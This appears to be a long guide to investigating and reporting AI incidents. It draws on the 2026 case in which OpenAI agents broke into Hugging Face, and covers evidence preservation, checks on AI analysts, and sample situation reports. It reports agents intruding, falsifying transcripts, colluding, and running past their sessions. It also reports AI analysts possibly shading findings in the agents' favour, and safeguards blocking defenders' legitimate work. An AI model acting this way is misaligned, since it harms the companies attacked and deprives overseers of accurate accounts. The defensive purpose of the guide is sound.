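The researchers depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they saw. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction, but the completeness test couldn't have caught a run missing from both the transcripts and the board. A developer could therefore also shape the evidence that an outside investigator sees.

OpenAI set the scope and could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The published report quotes only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models and delegated most of the analysis to them.

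These terms drew criticism. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, and suggests that the full story may not have come out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation the company would not have the final say over much of what investigators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its argument doesn't depend on the lawsuit. The arrangement was not new. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of its gpt-oss-120b model, it had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval under a nondisclosure agreement.

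METR partly replies in the report itself, which states on its first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its substantive claims. It praises OpenAI for bringing in outsiders before finishing its own investigation.

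The critics are right that this was a cooperative review in which OpenAI held most of the power, but that weakens some findings more than others. OpenAI had no reason to want a report that about 700 of its agents had attacked another company, so this finding is credible even though OpenAI could redact the text. Findings that something did not happen deserve more caution. For example, METR saw only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but it could have missed others if the records it received were incomplete or its searches worked poorly.

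Later terms were better in at least one respect. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models for safety risks, work inside the company for four months. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because it shows readers where evidence is missing. However, Mother Jones notes that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to.

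### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face's records confirmed what had happened inside Hugging Face better than any analysis of OpenAI's own transcripts could have. The two companies had begun separate investigations, and at first neither knew that they were looking at the same agents.

OpenAI says its responders traced the agents' activity to a storage account at another company, where the agents had kept files. On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in at Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

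The two matching credentials alone would not have proved a connection. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the two were among these. At that stage, OpenAI considered a connection only possible. The server address and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

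Hugging Face also reports cutting off the intruders on July 13, when METR's transcripts show the agents losing access. This agreement is stronger evidence than the transcripts alone, because the agents would have had to alter records at two companies consistently to fake it.

### Preserving evidence during an incident

These cases suggest a procedure for the response team. Most of it is quick if someone has prepared, and the first two steps should begin within the first hour.

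1. Preserve before repairing. The team should copy the affected storage, stop automatic deletion and save any files the system has left elsewhere, then clean up. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage in this way on July 5. If copying would delay containment, the team should first cut the system's connections, which stops the harm without destroying the records.
2. Keep the copies where the system cannot write. They need separate storage and new credentials that were never on the affected machines. The team should also calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can't show whether the file was accurate to begin with, so an early copy is worth more than a carefully protected late one.
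3. Record the versions. The team needs the exact version of the model, its system prompt, its classifiers, its tools and its permissions. It should also keep a copy of the model in a form that a few authorised people can run in isolation, so that they can test explanations later. Logging the exact time of every action from the start avoids the reconstruction that METR had to do.
4. Find a second source for each decisive fact. A fact is decisive if the team would act differently without it, so there should be only a handful at any moment.
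5. Discuss the incident on channels the system cannot read.

The fourth step requires independent sources. A transcript and a summary of that transcript count as one source, and so do two logs that an agent could edit with the same stolen password. The table gives examples.

| Decisive fact | Evidence the system could shape | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped | Its transcript has ended | Network and computing records for its machine |
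| It took no customer data | Its transcript shows no copying | The database's own access log |
| It broke into another company | Its reasoning describes a break-in | That company's records |
| A jailbreak produced dangerous instructions | The model claims to have complied | A specialist who reads the saved answer |

In METR's tracing test, one agent's message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript had ended, because a program the agent had started was still running. A team that relied on the transcript would have recorded the agent as finished.

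When there is only one source, the team can still act on it but should record the information as unconfirmed. The team should also consider which mistake would do more harm. If the only evidence that an agent has stopped is its own transcript, the team should cut off the agent's machine anyway, because doing so does little harm if the agent has finished.

The fifth step is easy to forget because staff are used to discussing incidents on their normal chat service. During the July attack, agents took credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and gained access to it. An agent with such access could learn which account the responders planned to block next and switch to another. The team should have a separate messaging service or conference call ready, with accounts that don't depend on the company's usual login system. It should also keep AI assistants out of those conversations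 if they run on the affected model or share its credentials, which may mean taking notes by hand for a few hours.

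## Can AI models be trusted to analyse the incident?

An incident team may preserve more records than people can read in the time available. METR's researchers, for example, had about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all.

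AI models can read this much quickly if the provider allows enough traffic. METR reports that OpenAI first let it process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. In this example, one pass through the transcripts would take 65 minutes at the lower limit and 6.5 minutes at the higher one. METR ran twelve searches over the full set, so the total would fall from 13 hours to 78 minutes. A team that plans to use a hosted model in an emergency should ask the provider about this limit beforehand.

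### How Hugging Face used AI

Hugging Face used language models both to detect the July 2026 break-in and to investigate it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a model sorts the company's security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

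Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine that the attackers had used as a base, and compared them with its own platform's logs. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed, but investigators can't tell which ones failed until they have looked at them. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take one person more than seven 40-hour weeks.

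The estimate of time saved is Hugging Face's own, and its disclosure gives no error rate. Some of the work is easy to check, though. The attackers had encrypted many of their programs, and a model helped decipher most of them. If it had deciphered one wrongly, the result would usually have been gibberish.

An explanation of why the attackers acted is harder to check than an account of what they did. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the hacking test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The conclusions probably differ because the two organisations had different records, not because of the model that analysed them. Even so, a team should be more cautious about a motive inferred from a log of actions than about the actions themselves.

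### When the model refuses to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the incident with frontier models from commercial providers. The requests had to include real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

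Classifiers also interfered with METR's analysis at OpenAI's own offices, until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity classifiers. METR calls this access "crucial for our work".

The providers can't easily fix this by adjusting a classifier, because a responder who wants to know what an exploit does and an attacker who wants to repair it may paste in the same code. The attacker can also claim to be a responder. A wide safety margin like Anthropic's makes the problem worse. The Stack, which covered the Hugging Face refusals, quotes the company as saying that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, a standard that a log full of working exploits doesn't meet even when a responder submits it.

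Providers can instead check who is asking. OpenAI started a scheme to do this, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced its expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. This conflicts with the view of Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, reported in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the scheme only after the attack. Hugging Face therefore apparently didn't have access when it needed it.

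Anthropic expanded its own scheme in October 2026, and its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is slow during an incident, so a team should apply in advance. On most products, an administrator must also switch the access on after approval. A security firm that works for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week.

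Safeguards may still block some permitted work by approved users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, which is for authorised penetration testers, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

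The model was carrying out attacks in this test, so a tier meant for defence should block most of the attempts. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks someone who is only reading the log of an attack. A team can find out by submitting the log of an old incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

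Anthropic's scheme also normally requires the company to retain customers' data, and an attack log may contain working passwords, which the team should remove before it submits anything. If the team replaces each password with a label such as "credential 17", the model can still follow where the attacker used it.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines. This seems right for any company that can afford the hardware, since no provider can then block the work. An AI developer can avoid refusals more easily by switching off its own classifiers, but it will then probably analyse the incident with its own model, which may be the one under investigation.

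### What METR's AI analysts got wrong

METR's analysts were agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages.

METR describes several kinds of error. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

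The analysts' early searches for deception also missed the falsified transcript entries, which METR discovered only through follow-up work. In the first message-tracing test, an analyst found only half as many writers of messages about the attack as OpenAI later found in the same transcripts.

METR also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and labelled the change "isolated diagnostics". The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and its answer was even further from the truth. It said the first analyst may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

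This weakens METR's finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, because that finding relies on searches by the same model. METR worries that its analysts described the agents' deception too charitably. It also thinks the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the bias doesn't all run in one direction.

METR can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled it on purpose. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about this might have made it more likely to side with them. METR noticed no lies, but it isn't confident it would have detected any. Most of the known errors look more like carelessness, since leaving data out of a chart didn't obviously protect the agents. The account of the malicious code change is harder to classify, because either bias or dishonesty could have produced it.

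METR also ran out of time to read everything its AI analysts wrote, and could not take in much of the output from three of its twelve searches. Using AI partly solved the problem of having too many transcripts to read, but it also produced too many reports.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. But it says a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. This is hard to dispute, since three people reading ten hours a day for six days would not have finished two of the transcripts in the example above.

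### How accurate are models in published tests?

Most published tests concern failures in cloud software. Researchers give a model the logs from a failure and ask for the root cause, the fault that led to everything else. One test, OpenRCA, contains 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of records. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in AI computing systems, reports that the best model solved about 11% of OpenRCA's cases, even with a specialised agent.

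The same paper describes Flow-of-Action, a system that makes several agents follow written operating procedures. It located the fault in 64% of cases, compared with about 35% for a basic agent. The two tests involve different tasks, so the 64% doesn't mean Flow-of-Action would do better on OpenRCA. Both results date from before March 2026, and newer models may need less guidance. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) argues that simple setups now diagnose faults better than hand-crafted agents.

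A high score can also hide a wrong diagnosis. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models often invent plausible causes, leave out technical details and repeat information already in the incident report. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, stopped users from uploading files. The model identified file uploads as the affected feature but attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. Its answer still received high scores because the scoring methods compare wording.

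In a simplified example, the correct answer is "File uploads failed due to a load balancer configuration change". The wrong answer "File uploads failed due to a backend database error" contains six of its ten words, while "Bad load balancer settings" is right but contains only two. Like the scoring method, a hurried incident lead could favour the wrong answer, because an accurate description of the symptoms makes a false explanation more convincing.

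Other tests don't score the explanation. *TriCalRAG* (2026) asks a model whether a short log excerpt shows an anomaly, how severe it is, what caused it and how to fix it, but automatically scores only the first answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that existing studies mainly report whether the final output was right, which reveals little about the reasoning behind it.

A response team can't use these results to estimate how often its own analyst will be wrong, because they concern broken software and the team may be studying an agent that tried to conceal what it did. The team has to measure the analyst's errors on its own records.

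### Checking the analysis

The first precaution is to use a model from another developer, which is less likely to share the blind spots of the model under investigation or to side with it. Hugging Face did this by accident, since it chose GLM-5.2 before it knew that the attackers were OpenAI's models. A developer may not want to send its research model's transcripts to a competitor, but it can run an open-weight model in house. If that model is much weaker, the team could search with its own model and use the outside one to review the findings. Using an outside model won't catch mistakes that both models make, which may be common because developers train their models on much of the same text.

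To estimate how much the analyst misses, someone should plant known events in a copy of the records before the analysis starts and keep the list from the analyst. Suppose the team plants 40, and the analyst flags 32 but mentions only ten in its summary. The analyst missed 20% in its search, and anyone who reads only the summary will miss 75%. With so few planted events, the search's true miss rate could be about 10% to 35%. Some of the events should look innocent, like the change labelled "isolated diagnostics", to test whether the analyst accepts the agent's description. The method can't measure how often the analyst misses a kind of event that nobody thought to plant. A dishonest analyst that recognised the planted events could also report those and leave out the real ones.

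Every claim should cite the transcript and step that support it. A simple program can then catch invented quotations within minutes by checking that each one appears in the transcript. The program should also check that the analyst has accounted for every record, so an analyst given 1,300 transcripts must list all 1,300 as read, empty or unreadable. A check like this might have caught the data missing from METR's chart. Checking citations can't establish that the analyst interpreted the passages fairly, that the records are genuine, or that the analyst left nothing out.

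The team should give the same question to two analysts and keep them apart, with separate storage and no access to each other's notes. This stops one from copying the other's conclusion and prevents them from coordinating, as the agents in the July attack did through a shared server. If each analyst misses 20% of events and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, both could miss nearly the same 20%. A person should look at every disagreement, but agreement is only modest evidence that the analysts are right.

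People also need to read random samples of the findings and of the records the analyst passed over. They should check every finding that would change a decision, because even if the average error rate is low, the one error could be about whether an agent is still running. Checking 20 such findings for half an hour each and 100 randomly sampled items for ten minutes each would take about 27 hours, or one long day for three people.

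The reviewer should open the raw transcript before reading the analyst's summary, because the summary might influence the verdict. Reviewers will still make mistakes. METR's researchers found short passages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, and a reviewer who checks only the findings won't see what the analyst left out.

A team can't do all this in the first hour, but it doesn't always need to. If an AI analyst reports that an attacker used a certain password, the team can replace the password immediately, since this does little harm if the analyst is wrong. A report that the attacker took no customer data needs much more checking, because the team may stop investigating if it believes the report. Hugging Face was suitably careful here. Its AI analysis took only hours, but the company said in its July 16 disclosure that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected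 customer data. In a later timeline, it reported that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests.

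## What belongs in a situation report, and how often should one be issued?

A situation report is a short, dated statement of what the team knows, what it judges, what it doesn't know, what has changed, and what somebody must decide. People who make decisions during an incident need to know several times a day what has been established and what is still being checked. Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 made the same distinction for customers.

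### Where the form comes from

US emergency services report the status of an incident on a form called ICS 209, named after the Incident Command System, the structure under which fire, police and medical services work together. The instructions in the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *ICS 209 Incident Status Summary* describe the form as a "snapshot in time" for decision-makers at every level above the incident. Officials also use it to divide scarce crews and equipment among incidents, so an incident can lose its share if its form is late or inaccurate.

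Each form covers the period since the previous one and gives separate figures for that period and for the whole incident. The person filling it in marks estimated numbers "est." and is not allowed to estimate deaths. The form also includes projections of how far the incident will spread and what resources will be needed over the next 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours. One person prepares the form and a more senior person approves it.

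Most incidents are too short or too small to need the form, so each agency sets a threshold. An older version, *Incident Status Summary*, normally required reports on wildfires of at least 100 acres, or 300 acres if they were mainly burning grass.

The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, writes for a wider readership that includes governments, charities and donors. OCHA's *Situation Report (Sitrep)* describes a concise document on current needs, the response, and gaps. It is worth reporting gaps in an AI incident too, because a list of the team's current work can hide tasks nobody has taken on, such as testing the model on one of the cloud platforms. IOM, the UN's migration agency, requires internal situation reports at the start of an emergency and also writes external ones. An AI developer should also keep internal and external reports separate, since an internal report may describe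 a jailbreak in enough detail for a leaked copy to spread it.

Software companies often use a live document instead. Google's *Managing Incidents* says keeping one is the incident commander's most important responsibility. Several people should be able to edit it at once, and it can be messy as long as it works and the most important information is at the top. Google warns against keeping it on the software the team is trying to repair. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* shows Google's invented example, in which a newly discovered sonnet overloads a Shakespeare search service. It lists the people in charge, the conditions for closing the incident, and the time the detailed status was last updated.

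A live document is useful to the people doing the work, but two managers who open it an hour apart may read different facts without realising it. A situation report stays fixed once the team issues it, so everyone can refer to the same version. A team can use both by writing each report from the live document, which takes much less time than asking everyone for updates.

### The fields an AI incident needs

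| Field | What goes in it | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the facts | When the information was true, and when the team issued the report | The numbers may have doubled since |
| Versions | The model, system prompt and classifiers in use | A test of last week's classifier may no longer apply |
| Confirmed | Facts with named evidence | The reader can act on these without further checks |
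| Judged | Conclusions, with their likelihood and the team's confidence | The reader can see how much could still change |
| Unknown | Open questions, with an owner and an expected time | The reader can decide whether to wait |
| Changes and corrections | What is new since the last report, and what earlier reports got wrong | The reader may have acted on the old version |
| Measures | What the team has done, and whether it worked | A measure that failed needs a replacement |
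| Decisions | What somebody must decide, who, and by when | Otherwise each reader may assume that another one will do it |
| Next report | A time, and the events that would bring it forward | The reader knows when silence is a bad sign |

Teams can easily forget to report whether a measure worked. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed its early July repairs had fixed the problem, but within days the agents rebuilt their message board through a completely different mechanism. A report on July 6 could truthfully have listed the repairs as complete. If the report had also required a statement of their effect, the accurate entry would have been "not yet known", which might have prompted someone to ask how the team would find out.

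The version field matters more in an AI incident than in a fire, because the developer keeps changing the system during the response. Suppose testers find at hour 5 that a jailbreak works half the time, and engineers update a classifier at hour 6. A manager who reads the result at hour 7 needs to know that it applies to the old classifier.

### How sure is the team?

Military intelligence staff grade a source separately from its claims. Under the Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, they give the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. They give each claim a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth.

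An anonymous forum user's claim to have a jailbreak would start at F6. If the team reproduces the jailbreak, the claim becomes F1, even though the team knows no more about the user. A researcher with a good record might be rated B. If that researcher reports that the same technique produces working malware, but specialists who try it get only broken code, the report might be graded B4. With a single grade for each report, both would fall somewhere in the middle, and readers couldn't tell that the user's claim had been confirmed while the researcher's was doubtful.

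The code also works for claims made by the system under investigation. An agent's statement that it has stopped might rate E6 until network records confirm it. Confirmation has to come from an independent source, so ten posts repeating the same forum user don't raise a claim's rating from 6 to 1.

Judgements need a further step, because readers attach different probabilities to words such as "likely". US intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary, set out in ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Moore (2026), in *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale*, lists the range for each term:

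| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A critic in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts seldom use the scale. The first objection seems overstated, since every range except the two at the ends is 10 to 25 points wide. The second is more serious. The critic, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, calls it "quite unlikely" that analysts will use the scale and defines this as less than 30%, which matches neither "very unlikely" (up to 20%) nor "unlikely" (up to 45%) on the scale. If experienced analysts don't keep to the definitions, tired engineers won't either, so a report should print the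 range beside each probability term.

Even a range can be too vague when a decision depends on a particular threshold, so the report should state which side of the threshold the probability falls on. In the earlier example of a monitor that raises many false alarms, pausing a test was worthwhile if the chance of a real incident exceeded 0.5%. A report of "almost no chance" would sound like a reason to carry on, but the term's range starts at 1%, so the team should still pause.

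Likelihood is different from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. A jailbreak that works in 2 of 4 attempts and one that works in 100 of 200 both have an estimated success rate of 50%, but the next few attempts could easily overturn the first estimate. ODNI wants analysts to state what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, which signs would change it. For a response team, one sentence is usually enough, such as "Low confidence, because we have read only 60 answers."

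### How Hugging Face revised its account

Hugging Face's public statements are a good test of these distinctions because the company first wrote about the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On July 16, it wrote that it had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. The company also said it had found "no evidence" of tampering with public models, and had "verified clean" the software it distributes. The second claim is stronger, since a company may find no evidence because it hasn't searched thoroughly.

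Hugging Face also admitted that it did not know which AI model had driven the attack. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI's own models had driven it during an internal evaluation, so both suggestions were wrong. Hugging Face had nothing to retract, because it had clearly labelled the matter unknown. A team that lists possible explanations should still add "or something else", so that readers don't assume one of those listed must be right.

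Hugging Face's detailed timeline of July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), answered the question about customer data, but its first version slightly overstated the finding. The original passage, copied in skybrian's post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* on a link-sharing site, described the customer content that the agents accessed as test solutions "stored in five datasets". By August 3, when Schneier on Security quoted the same passage, Hugging Face had reworded it to present this as a judgment rather than a confirmed fact, saying that the five datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests and their solutions.

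Another correction affected a different company, Modal Labs. The timeline originally described the agents' outside base as a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", and readers could easily have concluded that the agents had hacked the provider, Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said a customer had left an endpoint open to anyone on the internet and Modal's own platform was not compromised, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported on July 29 that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its post to make this clear.

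Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also corrects the duration of the incident. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. Another company that checked only the shorter period for signs of the same agents would have missed the beginning of the campaign.

Dubach argues that these revisions would have been a failure only if they had been made silently. This seems right, though Forlini's description suggests that Hugging Face came close to doing that with the Modal edit. People who have read a page have little reason to reread it. Willison's (2026) blog post *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, named after the timeline, had quoted the wording about the provider on July 28, and skybrian's copy still has the stronger claim about the datasets. A response team should therefore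 send each correction to everyone who received the original, and quote the statement it replaces.

Dubach also recommends reporting access, modification and publication in separate sentences. The agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, but the company found no unauthorised changes in the software it distributes. Reporting only that "our software is safe" would leave out the permission, which the company had to revoke.

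### Three sample reports

In the invented jailbreak, the team issues a report every three hours, and each one describes the situation as it stood half an hour earlier. The first report, which follows, shows how the fields work in practice.

| Field | Report 1 |
|---|---|
| Time of the facts | Hour 3 |
| Versions | Main model, release 7; request classifier, version 12 |
| Confirmed | A publicly posted technique gets past the safeguards. It worked in 9 of 20 attempts on a test copy. A log search has found 100 accounts using it. |
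| Judged | Most of these users very likely (80–95%) got it from the post. Moderate confidence: their wording matches, but the post may itself be a copy. |
| Unknown | How dangerous the answers are (specialists will give a first view at hour 6); how fast the technique is spreading; whether it works on the fallback model |
| Changes and corrections | None; first report |
| Measures | Staff have saved the last 30 days of logs. Nothing blocks the technique yet. |
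| Decisions | Incident lead, by hour 4: switch on a filter for the posted wording? It would interrupt about one harmless conversation in 1,000. |
| Next report | Hour 6, or sooner if specialists find a dangerous answer |

The lead can use this report to decide on the filter, because the technique works and the filter does little damage. Shutting down the chatbot would be hard to justify while the severity is unknown. The report gives no growth rate because the team has only one count so far, though it will have several by hour 12.

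| Field | Report 4 |
|---|---|
| Time of the facts | Hour 12 |
| Versions | Main model, release 7; request classifier, version 12; new filter, version 1 |
| Confirmed | Two searches have found 800 accounts. The fallback model is not affected. |
| Judged | About 1,200 accounts have used the technique (est.), probably a minimum. The answers are very unlikely (5–20%) to add much to what attackers can freely find. Low confidence: specialists have read 60 answers, all in English. One answer that gave new help against a real target would change this. |
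| Unknown | What is happening in the fifth of traffic that the developer doesn't store |
| Changes and corrections | 400 more accounts since hour 9. Specialists have given a first view of severity. |
| Measures | Filter on since hour 4. It blocks the posted wording, but users have reworded it, and the number of accounts still doubles every three hours. It interrupts about 800 harmless conversations an hour. |
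| Decisions | Head of product, by hour 15: offer the fallback model to businesses that can't work without file uploads? Operations: prepare to switch off uploads at hour 18.5 if the count passes 1,600. |
| Next report | Hour 15, or sooner if specialists change their view of severity |

The report shows the lead that the filter isn't containing the technique and that a more disruptive measure may follow in six hours. The team can wait for the count at hour 18 because the severity is low. The head of product has time to prepare customers and decides to offer them the fallback model.

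| Field | Report 6 |
|---|---|
| Time of the facts | Hour 18 |
| Versions | Main model, release 7; request classifier, version 12; new filter, version 2 |
| Confirmed | The searches have found 1,300 accounts. This is below 1,600, so uploads stay on. |
| Judged | The spread is likely (55–80%) to be slowing. Moderate confidence: late records from one cloud platform could raise the latest count. |
| Unknown | Whether anyone has used the technique on the fallback model (log search due at hour 20) |
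| Changes and corrections | CORRECTION: Report 4 said, "The fallback model is not affected." This was wrong. The technique worked on it in 6 of 50 attempts. Also, 250 more accounts since hour 15. The estimate of 1,200 was for hour 12 and is out of date. |
| Measures | Version 2 of the filter, on since hour 16, covers the reworded technique; its effect is not yet known. Twelve businesses have moved to the fallback model. |
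| Decisions | Head of product, by hour 19: move the twelve businesses back? |
| Next report | Hour 24, or sooner if anyone has used the technique on the fallback model |

The correction makes the decision easy. The businesses moved because they might have lost uploads on the main model, but uploads are staying on and the fallback model is vulnerable too. If the report had only added the new test result, the head of product might not have connected it with a decision made hours earlier.

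Testers had tried the technique ten times on the fallback model without success. Ten failures are too few to rule a technique out, but the writer of Report 4 described the model as "not affected". If the writer had put "no success in ten attempts", the report would have needed no correction, and the head of product might have asked for more tests before moving anybody.

### How often to report

If the number of accounts doubles at a steady rate, the growth between reports is

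growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

If an incident doubles in size every three hours and reports are issued every six, each report describes an incident four times as large as the last. A lead who approved a measure for 200 accounts would next hear about 800.

More frequent reports take time from the people who are trying to stop the incident. Suppose ten responders are on duty, and each report takes them an hour and a half of work in total: 45 minutes for the writer, and 15 minutes each for three people who supply and check facts. The costs over 12 hours are:

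| Interval | Reports in 12 hours | Hours of work | Share of the team's time | Growth between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 36 | 30% | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 12 | 18 | 15% | 1.3 times |
| 3 hours | 4 | 6 | 5% | 2 times |
| 6 hours | 2 | 3 | 2.5% | 4 times |

Reporting every three hours seems reasonable here. It takes only three more hours of work than reporting every six hours, and it halves the growth between reports. Hourly reports would take another 12 hours of work, which might be better spent testing the filter. They would be justified if the answers were dangerous enough for the lead to reconsider a shutdown every hour.

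A short report on time is usually better than a thorough one that arrives late, because readers rely on the previous report until the next one arrives. Just before Report 2 arrives at hour 6.5, they are still using facts from hour 3, and the number of accounts has since grown by a factor of 2^(3.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.2. If writing took two hours instead of half an hour, the factor would be about 3.2.

Rootly (2026), which sells incident management software, recommends status updates every 15 to 30 minutes during active incidents. Writing a full report that often would take far too much of the team's time, but sending a one-line message with the latest count is sensible. If each message takes five minutes, sending one every half hour would take two hours of work over 12 hours.

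OCHA tried something similar with its online Digital Situation Report. OCHA's *Changes to the workflow* argued that more frequent updates need not mean more work, because an office that published six articles once a month could publish one or two every week instead. OCHA withdrew the product in December 2024. Small, frequent updates work best when each one makes sense alone. An incident lead who had to assemble the count, the severity and the state of the filter from separate messages could easily combine facts from different hours.

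### Changing the schedule

The team should issue a report early if the severity rises, a measure fails, someone is acting on what the model told them, or an earlier report contained an error that somebody may have relied on. So the team should have sent the correction about the fallback model as soon as testers confirmed the result, and repeated it in Report 6. An early report only needs to state what has changed, and the regular one should still go out at its usual time.

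The team can lengthen the interval between reports as growth slows. Between hours 12 and 18 the count rose from 800 to 1,300, or about 1.6 times, so a six-hour interval now allows less growth than the three-hour one did at the start. Waiting for two consecutive reports of slower growth is safer, because records that arrive late can make growth appear to slow. One report of faster growth should be enough to shorten the interval again, since an unnecessary report wastes an hour and a half but a missed surge could do real harm.

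Shift changes need more than a situation report, because it leaves out half-finished work and hunches. *Async on-call handoff template (copy-paste for Slack, Notion, or Google Docs)* (2026), a guide from the software company incident.io, recommends a written handover that covers active incidents, recent system changes, known workarounds and pending tasks. It allows 10 to 15 minutes for writing and 20 to 30 minutes of total overlap between the two engineers, and reserves live calls for the most serious incidents. A mass jailbreak would surely qualify. The incoming engineer should explicitly accept responsibility, because otherwise each may think the other is in charge. The next report should also name the new lead, because someone with an urgent question may otherwise try to reach the old one.

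Shift changes are best timed for just after a report goes out, rather than just as one is due. If a shift ends at hour 15, the outgoing lead could issue the hour-15 report before leaving, and the incoming lead would have nearly three hours to learn the situation before writing the next one. In Google's example, updates instead go out at least every four hours and whenever the communications lead changes.

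The team should report on time even when nothing has changed. If the hour-24 report doesn't arrive, readers can't tell whether the incident is quiet, the writer is overwhelmed or the log search has broken. They will probably call responders to find out, which takes more time than a short report would. "No new accounts since hour 18" is useful only if somebody has checked, so the writer should add when the searches ran and confirm that they ran normally.

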